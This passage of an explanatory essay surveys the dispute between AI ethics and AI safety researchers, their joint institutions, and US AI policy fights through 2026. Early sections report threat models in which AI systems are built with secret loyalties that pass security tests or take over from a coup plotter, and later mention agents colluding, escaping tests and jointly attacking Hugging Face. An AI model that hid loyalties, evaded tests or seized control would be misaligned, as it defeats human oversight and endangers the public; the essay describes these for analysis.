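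A forum summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*, starts from a point that Kulveit and colleagues also make, that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. But Davidson and colleagues are concerned with someone who seizes power deliberately, not with a gradual loss of human influence. They describe three ways in which AI could make this easier:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
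- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed their security tests and later took orders from her.
- A few senior people could have exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

In all three cases the AI does what someone wants, so solving the alignment problem would not prevent the coup. It might even help a plotter, who needs machines that follow instructions reliably.

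Some of the proposed safeguards would suit AI Now. Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee the leading AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Brennan and colleagues also worry about dependence on one supplier, though their example is an outage that hits banks, hospitals and schools at once because they all use the same cloud company. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most advanced ones among several parties. Sharing access is less drastic than publishing the weights, but the recommendation is still a safety argument against leaving a powerful model under one company's control.

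A coup could also lead to the loss of control that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in a comment that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take over instead.

The two groups still disagree about the technology and the remedy. Brennan and colleagues call artificial general intelligence a mythology that serves the industry, and they want to break up big technology companies and reject the current push for ever larger models. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become more broadly capable than people, and most of their safeguards would leave the companies in place. Their argument also counts against ending the race by having a government merge the leading companies into a single project. No domestic rival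 would be pushing the project to hurry, but the people in charge would have the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

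## What do safety researchers object to in AI ethics?

Most of the public criticism between the two fields has come from AI ethics. Häggström concluded in his 2024 essay that calls for the other side to leave the limelight come "overwhelmingly" from ethicists, though he had expected to find about equal hostility on both sides. In his experience, safety researchers object to the demand that they stop talking about AI safety, but almost never to ethicists' work itself. The exceptions he found were an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and comparisons, such as Hinton's, that treat bias as less serious than human extinction.

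Häggström sympathises with AI safety, and his evidence is his own reading and conversations. A lack of complaints can also have causes other than respect. According to the 2022 Vox column, people in alignment often don't know what problems the ethicists are working on. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that some people in long-term AI policy ignore or minimise the harm AI does now. People who have never read a field's work have no reason to ask its researchers to be quiet, and the side with more money has less to gain from asking.

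### Do the critics answer the argument?

Häggström mainly objects that ethicists dismiss existential risk but seldom say which premise of the argument for it is wrong. He also finds that their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection." His example is a debate he had in October 2023 with Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Since he was her opponent, his verdict on her arguments is weak evidence by itself.

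Swoboda and colleagues support part of the complaint. They found plenty of scepticism in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, but hardly any scholarly work making a systematic case against existential risk. One exception they name is a paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher) similarly told a newspaper in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

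Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon that a machine can know our values without sharing them. This reply also works against Mitchell, though she did give an argument, even if it was a weak one.

Dignum's position is harder to classify. Carnegie Council, an ethics nonprofit that interviewed her for a 2026 podcast, summarises it as the view that AI is not inevitable but reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build. This doesn't refute Häggström, who says only that disaster threatens if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment. Dignum questions whether people have to keep building them, and safety researchers who want to halt development would agree with her that people can choose to stop.

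The complaint is fair against anyone who publicly calls the risk a fantasy without giving a reason. It is weak against AI ethics as a field, because most ethics papers never mention AI safety, and a researcher who studies lending software has no obligation to rebut Bostrom.

Häggström also suggests three psychological reasons why ethicists dismiss the risk, and he calls this the most speculative part of his essay:

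- Ethicists often begin talks by joking that *Terminator*-style scenarios are outside their subject, and people who repeat a joke often enough may come to believe it.
- Many ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups. A disaster that kills everyone equally doesn't fit this picture, so they may accept even weak evidence against it.
- Safety researchers have talked so much about people thousands or millions of years from now that the danger may sound less urgent than they believe it is.

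Nobody seems to have tested these explanations. Häggström looks for a psychological cause because he assumes that ethicists with strong arguments would have used them. But ethicists might think the risk is too unlikely to be worth their time, which is how most people treat most predictions of doom. A critic could also invent equally plausible explanations for the views of safety researchers, who get jobs, status and a sense of mission from the danger. The point about future generations is still useful, because safety researchers can respond by talking about people alive now.

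### Is company ethics work just public relations?

The Vox column reported that many people in alignment regarded much of the ethics work at top AI companies as "glorified public relations". On this view, an ethics team helps a company avoid embarrassment and claim that it cares, but doesn't change the overall course of AI development. This doesn't match Häggström's impression that safety researchers don't mind the ethicists' actual work.

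Ethicists have said much the same about their employers. In 2020 Meredith Whittaker wrote that she had an AI ethics joke, but couldn't tell it until the public relations department, the lawyers and the company's partners in the Department of Defense had approved it. According to Vox, many ethics researchers said they would like to do more, but their companies don't treat their work as a technical priority.

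The objection therefore applies more to employers than to the researchers they hire. Google may have wanted an ethics team partly for its reputation, but Timnit Gebru and her colleagues wrote a paper that managers told her to withdraw, which suggests the paper was not written for public relations. The objection also does not apply to ethicists at universities and independent institutes, since they have no AI company's image to protect.

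Company safety teams are open to the same charge. Vox noted that many alignment researchers make it against colleagues who build more powerful systems and say this will teach them how to make such systems safe. The most pessimistic think that nearly all ethics, safety and alignment work is really work on more powerful AI "but with better PR". Roytburg and Miller mention "safetywashing", a critics' term for treating benchmark scores and staged attacks as if they settled whether a system is aligned. Häggström himself observes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at least pay lip service to safety while racing ahead. Anyone who judges ethics teams by whether they changed the industry's course has to judge safety teams the same way.

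### Is "justice" too vague to build into a system?

Roytburg and Miller describe, without endorsing, an engineer's complaint that they call the "Scoping Argument". According to this complaint, a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally important, but no one can tell from it what to change in a model's design or training.

This objection has not applied to fairness for about a decade. Researchers have defined several kinds of fairness precisely enough to prove which ones conflict. The dispute over COMPAS prompted much of this work, but the mathematics applies to any system that sorts people into two classes.

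Suppose a lender's software flags applicants who it predicts will default. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in group B, 20% would. The software has a precision of 0.8 in both groups, which means that 80% of the people it flags really would default. It also has a detection rate of 0.8 in both, so it flags 80% of the people who would default. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

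| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group, even though the software is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of defaulters in each. A precision of 0.8 means one mistaken flag for every four correct ones. Group A has more defaulters, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more mistaken ones. It also has fewer reliable borrowers, so those mistakes fall on fewer people.

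The identity that Chouldechova used for COMPAS gives the same false-positive rates. It multiplies the ratio of defaulters to reliable borrowers (1 in group A and 0.25 in group B) by the ratio of mistaken to correct flags (0.25) and by the detection rate (0.8). This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Once the lender has fixed the precision and the detection rate, the false-positive rates follow, and better programming cannot change them.

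A lender that wants equal false-positive rates has to give up something else. It could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep the precision at 0.8, but then the software would catch only 20% of group A's defaulters. Or it could let group B's rate rise to 20% and keep the detection rate at 0.8, but then half the people the software flagged in group B would be reliable borrowers.

Settling for approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that their conditions for fair risk scores can all be approximately met at once only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal rates of the predicted outcome.

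Chouldechova also showed how to turn such a gap into a measure of harm that engineers can use. In her example, judges give a longer sentence to everyone with a high risk score. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If the lender charges an extra $2,000 to everyone it flags, reliable borrowers in group A pay on average $2,000 × (0.20 − 0.05) = $300 more than reliable borrowers in group B.

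The mathematics doesn't determine which kind of fairness the lender should choose. That is a reason for a legislature or regulator to decide, but it doesn't make the demand for fairness vague. The law already makes this choice in some areas. Chouldechova notes that employers or universities may have to accept equal proportions of different groups, which is another definition of fairness. The lender's software would fail that definition too, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

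The objection is stronger against demands for inclusion. Nobody can program "give gig workers a say" into a model. The demand is about how a company makes decisions, and the company could meet it by giving workers seats on a board or a right of appeal. Still, whoever makes the demand has to explain which workers would get a say, over what, and what happens when they disagree with one another.

AI safety has the same problem with "human values". Häggström writes that an AI's goals must match human values, "or whatever values it is we want it to pursue", which leaves open the hardest part, deciding which values those are. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers borrow participatory methods from AI ethics to work this out. The word "existential" is not much clearer. Swoboda and colleagues complain that Joy Buolamwini's book moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural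 violence without separating them. They also complain that an article by Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

### Arguing from associations and motives

Häggström is angriest about a 2024 essay in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the movements they call TESCREAL. He accuses them of "grievance archaeology", meaning that they spend page after page linking these movements to discredited ideas such as eugenics and racism.

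Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Häggström says they left out the last 14 words of the sentence, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently." The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent to problems he called urgent. It doesn't change how he ranked the threats, though, and Gebru could have quoted the whole sentence and still objected to that ranking.

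In a 2024 podcast, Torres made a better argument than guilt by association. Torres said that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down can't be trusted as allies, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström concedes there are some signs of this. The leading companies race while claiming to care about safety, and until a few years ago many people in AI safety avoided talking about slowing down because they feared sounding like Luddites.

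Many safety researchers would presumably accept part of Torres's prediction, since they want the benefits of a superintelligence that does what people intend. Torres objects even to a superintelligence of that kind, and regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project. Torres and these researchers disagree about what kind of future to want, and the history of eugenics doesn't settle that disagreement.

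These are complaints about particular writers, and people on the safety side have similar habits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite some critics who attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety and others who dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical" or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. They warn that such attacks confuse newcomers and push out people with mixed or uncertain views. Häggström himself offers psychological explanations of his opponents' motives, although he first argues that the risk is real and clearly labels the explanations as speculation.

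### Does AI ethics cost AI safety its allies?

Some safety advocates keep their distance from AI ethics for tactical reasons. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls AI ethics "left-coded" and considers association with it one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become partisan in the near future. In the worst case, one American party would then oppose safety measures on principle. The post compares this to gun control, which experts and officials mostly treated as a question of public safety until the National Rifle Association made the right to bear arms its main cause in 1977. It advises safety advocates neither to join AI ethics nor to appear to oppose it. The writer admits to not being an expert on the subject and used language models for some of the research.

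This objection is irrelevant to whether ethicists are right. Ethicists also couldn't do much about it. If a researcher finds that software underestimates how sick Black patients are, that finding is about race no matter how neutrally the researcher words it.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar complaint about AI safety's own leading figures. It imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, campaigns to have it deflected, and keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how serious the asteroid was. The essay accepts that safety advocates need politics to get treaties and licensing, but argues that they should drop "hobby politics", such as their opinions on housing or the Middle East. By that test, racial discrimination does not count as hobby politics for AI ethicists, because it is one of the main things they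 study.

Both pieces rely on analogies that don't clearly support their advice. *Second Cause* partly blames climate activists for taking up too many other causes, but it also says that industries spent decades and billions portraying climate policy as left-wing, so more disciplined activists might have done no better. The forum post's example of success is the ozone layer, where industry helped find a solution, so good messaging may not have been the deciding factor.

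One reader of *Second Cause* thought avoiding the left had been the real mistake. This reader argued that if people worried about AI safety had been part of the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives and less willing to join companies that ended up racing each other. Another participant doubted that politics had much to do with it, because most people at AI companies seemed fairly apolitical and just liked working on interesting technology.

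## What have attempts to join the two fields achieved?

Some safety advocates would rather keep AI ethics at a distance, but other people have tried for years to get the two fields to work together. They have set up conferences and expert panels, run a few experiments and drawn up lists of shared problems. Joint research is still rare, and it is hard to find a law or AI product that clearly turned out better because the fields cooperated.

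### New factions, shared policies or a broader science

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. Both camps include "societalists", who care about what AI does to society, and "intellectualists", who mainly want to build clever machines. Baum suggested making this second distinction the dividing line instead.

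The societalists would try to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They would also support technical research that makes any kind of AI more beneficial, and policies that cover both present and future systems. Baum expected that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because researchers and politicians were more interested in it.

Baum's new division is hard to apply today. Companies build AI largely for money, a motive that fits neither faction, and most of them say they do it for the good of society. Baum also accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, and much of the dispute between ethics and safety is about that.

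*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes that the two camps cooperate on selected policies, and explicitly rejects a full merger. This cooperation would rest on what legal theory calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, two judges can agree that a defendant should win while holding different theories of the constitution.

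Ethicists and safety researchers can campaign for the same bill without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. For example, both might support a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents to a public agency. An ethicist might support it because a faulty benefits system can ruin thousands of families before anyone notices, and a safety researcher because AI agents that escape from a test could be an early sign of something worse.

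Agreement between the two fields becomes harder when a law has to define a "serious" incident. A threshold of $100 million in damage would exclude a benefits system that wrongly takes $5,000 from each of 10,000 families, because the total is $50 million. It would also exclude an AI escape that hurt nobody, which may be exactly what a safety researcher wants to hear about. Researchers in both fields would object to the threshold but would want to change it in different ways, so even if they agreed on the need for a bill, they would still have to bargain over its contents.

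The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *Science* in 2023 that AI safety research should take a sociotechnical approach. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), their complaint was that the prevailing technical agenda can't answer questions about how to hold AI companies accountable. For example, a technical team might test how often a benefits chatbot gives wrong answers, while a sociotechnical team would also ask whether overworked staff check those answers and whether claimants can appeal.

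America's National AI Advisory Committee similarly recommended that the country's new AI Safety Institute treat safety as "an expansive field". This shows that the idea had reached the federal government, but not whether the recommendation changed anyone's research.

### What happened when the two sides met

In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford for safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes the presentations and the audience's objections.

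One of the best arguments for including more people came from a mathematical proof within AI safety. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had modeled a person who cares about several things but can tell a machine to pursue only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes her arbitrarily badly off, because it diverts resources from whatever its objective omits. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof works just as well if the things matter to different people.

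Suppose an app's owner has 90 minutes of staff time a day for three groups of users, and each group's satisfaction grows with the square root of the minutes it gets. If the objective counts all three groups, each gets 30 minutes. If it counts only the first two, they get 45 each and the third gets nothing. In the general theorem, there is no limit to how much an excluded group can lose.

Some in the audience doubted that real systems fit the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes the things people care about are independent, but an improvement for the first two groups might also help the third. Still, this is a rare case where a core safety argument supports a demand from AI ethics without anyone having to redefine either.

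Two companies have also tried letting outsiders help decide how a model should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and kept the rules that had enough support. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test, so a training method from AI safety helped with a problem from AI ethics. An audience member worried that keeping only popular rules would favour the majority.

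Google DeepMind used focus groups instead, with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. The rules from these discussions differed in important ways from the ones developers had used, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. The audience questioned how much democratic legitimacy this could have when a leading AI developer ran the study and its researchers, rather than the participants, turned the discussions into rules. The speakers shared some of these doubts about companies leading such projects.

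### Five problems to work on together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't try to reconcile the communities or their philosophies. They look for shared research problems, and find five in the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own:

- Validity of evaluations. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". Some version of this problem came up in 123 of the 163 papers.
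- Conflicts between safeguards. Methods that make a language model less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups. Making a model both private and resistant to attack is harder than doing either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study these conflicts systematically and find out who gets hurt.
- Open models. Safety researchers mostly ask who might misuse a published model, and ethics researchers ask who controls it and who can afford it. Technical work that takes both questions seriously is missing.
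- The safety of many interacting systems. Agents that are safe individually may collude, or all fail at once because they share a component. Only six papers dealt with this. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents carried out together, suggests that the subject deserves more.
- Public oversight of competition. Papers from both fields largely agree that racing undermines safety. They disagree about whether companies and governments can make a credible, enforceable promise to cooperate.

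Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did. Yet it came up in seven of the 26 ethics papers that attacked AI safety. Ethicists evidently have a lot to say about oversight, but in this small sample they mostly raised it when arguing against AI safety.

Nearly half of the bridging papers discussed discrimination and similar harms as a risk. But techniques for measuring or reducing unfair outcomes appeared in only 18% to 25% of the papers in each of the three engaged modes, compared with 30% of the papers that ignored the other field. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, bridging papers cite discrimination as a concern more often than they help to reduce it.

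### Conferences and panels

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, recommended the talks by Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and by Kate Crawford and the journalist Maria Ressa. Crawford's presence is significant because in 2016 she had written in the *New York Times* that the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination and inequality, and Baum quoted her as a typical presentist.

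The second conference, at UNESCO in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms, with speakers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the human rights group WITNESS. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

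Both sides take part in the IASEAI conferences, but a panel on human rights in one room and a talk on alignment in another would only be what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the first conference was also by invitation, and people had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract. Critics who think AI safety is worthless were therefore unlikely to apply.

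The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its first full edition, in January 2025, classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, and it also covered jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and had no separate section on bias. Ethics researchers could reasonably conclude that whether a joint report covers their concerns depends on how its editors define its scope.

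The United Nations created its International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and selected the members in February 2026. The panel is supposed to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's deliberations. At an event in New York that September, AFP asked about Jacob Coxon's warning and similar statements. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful." Ressa said people had talked for too long as if AI risk were either existential or unimportant. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and warned against shouting because others can shout just as loudly.

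Barral's employer has an interest in keeping the public calm, so her remark is weak evidence that the camps are reconciling. Bengio's is stronger evidence because he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. But he asked for a calmer discussion of the danger and did not say that it was small. People who disagree completely about the chance of extinction could all accept that request.

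Bengio has a prominent role in all three institutions. This probably helps them, since he has been unusually willing to take both kinds of harm seriously. It also means they are less independent of one another than they look.

### Has any of it worked?

Papers that bridge the two fields are still rare. Even among papers in one field that mentioned the other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only about one in 20 as bridging.

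The existing connections may also depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network of 4,564, the share of collaborations inside a camp rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. These figures probably reflect only which way authors lean, but the fields would probably become more separate if a few hundred of these well-connected authors moved to other topics.

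Neither study can show whether the new institutions are working. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, five months after the first IASEAI conference, and Roytburg and Miller's data also end in 2025. Most papers that grew out of conversations at that conference in Paris would have appeared later. Someone could repeat both studies in a few years and check whether people who attended the conferences had started writing papers with the other side. Even then, any increase might not be due to the conferences, because those who attend are probably more open to such work to begin with.

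Joint political campaigns are another possible measure. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that brought different groups together, including one on covering general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, one on restricting nonconsensual deepfakes and one on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. These are close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. The final AI Act does cover general-purpose models, but many others had also lobbied for that, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

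### The case against joining

A field that criticises companies may lose its independence if it works too closely with people those companies employ or fund. Gebru's departure from Google is the obvious warning. Google DeepMind's focus groups raise a similar but less obvious problem, because a company can consult marginalised people, publish the results and still make every decision itself. Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher who spoke at Stanford, warned that structural harm can persist even when more people are included. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not analyse the influence of private funding, though they say it may be a main cause of hostility between the fields. Kasirzadeh works partly at Google DeepMind.

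This is a good argument against taking certain jobs and grants, but a weaker one against cooperation in general. Crawford can speak at a conference with Hinton and criticise AI companies the next day. An ethics institute that gets most of its budget from a joint fund with an AI company would find such criticism harder.

A second worry is that one field will absorb the other's vocabulary. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observes that Kamala Harris's speech in London won applause for including present harms but also firmly tied policymaking to "safe AI". Once politicians call everything safety, people with complaints about wages, privacy or power have to present them as safety problems to get a hearing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope that a broad definition will bring bias and privacy into the centre of the field, but politicians don't have to use their definition. Tech Policy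 Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights included discrimination under safety. California's SB 1047, two years later, had "safe" in its title but was about catastrophes. A legislator could pass a bill like that and claim to have dealt with AI safety, even though it would do nothing for someone denied a loan by biased software.

Joining the fields could also produce a false consensus. Roytburg and Miller conclude that "a truly safe system must be just", which is easy to agree with but isn't true in every sense of "safe". A surveillance system could stay completely under its owner's control and still be deeply unjust. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap in people's desire for beneficial outcomes from AI, but hardly anyone wants harmful outcomes, so this overlap is weak evidence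 that the two fields agree.

Even careful research can make the fields look closer than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to record 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers, and only about 17 of those positions rejected the risk or remedy. Yet 32 of the papers were attacks on the other field. One of the codes was "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives", so a paper that attacked the idea of superintelligence could count as an endorsement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise the general danger of overstating agreement. They want a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of values, and they accept that some disagreements should remain.

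Some critics reject bringing the sides together. Emily Bender titled a July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", and the word "schism" implies that the two were once united. Bristow and colleagues think that people who oppose bridging are a minority, but give no count. They report that some in AI ethics want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could acknowledge this without giving up any of their argument.

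## How did pro-acceleration politics after 2024 change relations between the camps?

In 2024 Häggström argued that nobody can fully understand the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety without considering a third group, the accelerationists. They think the greatest danger is that excessive caution and regulation will slow or stop AI, and they want companies to develop it quickly with few legal restraints. His examples include the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun.

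Häggström found that people had suggested every possible alliance of two of the three camps (ethics, safety and accelerationism) against the third. He wanted ethics and safety to unite against accelerationism, because both call for caution. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether existential risk is real, LeCun sided with Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, against Bengio and Tegmark. Émile Torres grouped AI safety with accelerationism, because both have roots in the same futurist movements. After the American government adopted much of the accelerationist programme in 2025, all three alliances appeared in practice, depending on the issue.

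### What governments dropped and what they kept

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered present harms as well as the most advanced models. On 11 February, his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also said that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics in AI ethics had raised the same suspicion about the extinction statement.

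Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore kept much of the safety agenda but dropped its focus on bias, one of the main subjects of AI ethics.

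In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had removed terms used by both camps from its instructions to researchers who worked with the American AI Safety Institute. The agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

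In July Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it described as distorting AI. The order covers only government purchases, so researchers remained free to study these subjects, but companies that want federal contracts have less reason to employ people who do. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, told the standards agency to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommended research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, as well as government testing of advanced models for national security risks. Technical safety research was evidently compatible with a plan for acceleration, unlike calls to slow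 down.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that some people in AI safety already worried that if "safety" came to include bias and content moderation, conservatives would treat it all as "woke AI". Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. The British decision partly supports his view, because the government kept the risks that were easiest to separate from arguments about race and gender. But the American instructions deleted "AI safety" as well, so a narrower definition might not have helped much there.

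### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and many states have written their own. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop them by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked laws on biased hiring software and on catastrophic risk, so both camps had a reason to oppose it.

Demand Progress (2025), a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, says it led a coalition of more than 140 organisations against the moratorium. It also ran a campaign with the Tech Oversight Project and Encode to track senators' votes. Encode belongs to both camps. Its founder started it in 2020 to oppose risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system, and in 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic risk.

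On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The two camps don't deserve most of the credit, because Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise that she thought did too little to protect children and musicians.

Other attempts followed, including Senator Ted Cruz's proposal in September to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, for up to ten years in all. Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do* pointed out that few federal rules apply to developers of the most advanced models, so the exemptions would matter more in areas such as health care and finance. Much of the classic research on algorithmic bias comes from those areas.

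In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

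A safety bill in Utah did no better, though a Republican, Doug Fiefia, had written it. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader in a letter that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. These two cases are the best evidence for Häggström's preferred alliance, since the same administration opposed a law that AI ethics advocates wanted and a bill that AI safety advocates wanted.

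Other states carried on. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In Congress, meanwhile, later proposals treated the two kinds of law differently:

| Federal proposal | State laws on uses of AI, such as hiring | State laws on the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
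| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Some frozen, according to critics | Frozen for three years, with federal audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly kept | New duties blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Planned rewrite, November 2026 | Mostly kept | Kept if stricter than the federal law |

The camps could easily oppose the moratorium together because it threatened both kinds of law, but a narrower proposal can divide them. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the June draft as a trade: the industry would get the override of many state laws it had long wanted, and Congress would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI. A safety advocate might accept that bargain, while someone who cares mainly about consumer protection would lose state laws in exchange for rules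 on a different problem.

The bargain didn't win over either side at first. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt that included unions and consumer advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two sides objected to the same text for different reasons, so a revised bill could satisfy one without gaining the other's support.

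The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it leaves alone the state rules for businesses that use AI. Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two sponsors, proposed in November that the federal law should only set a minimum, which stricter states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

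At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia suggested that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both men oppose a broad federal ban on state laws. Fiefia's plan would divide the two camps' concerns between the states and the federal government, whereas Butler's would require Congress to take on both.

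### What each camp got in Connecticut

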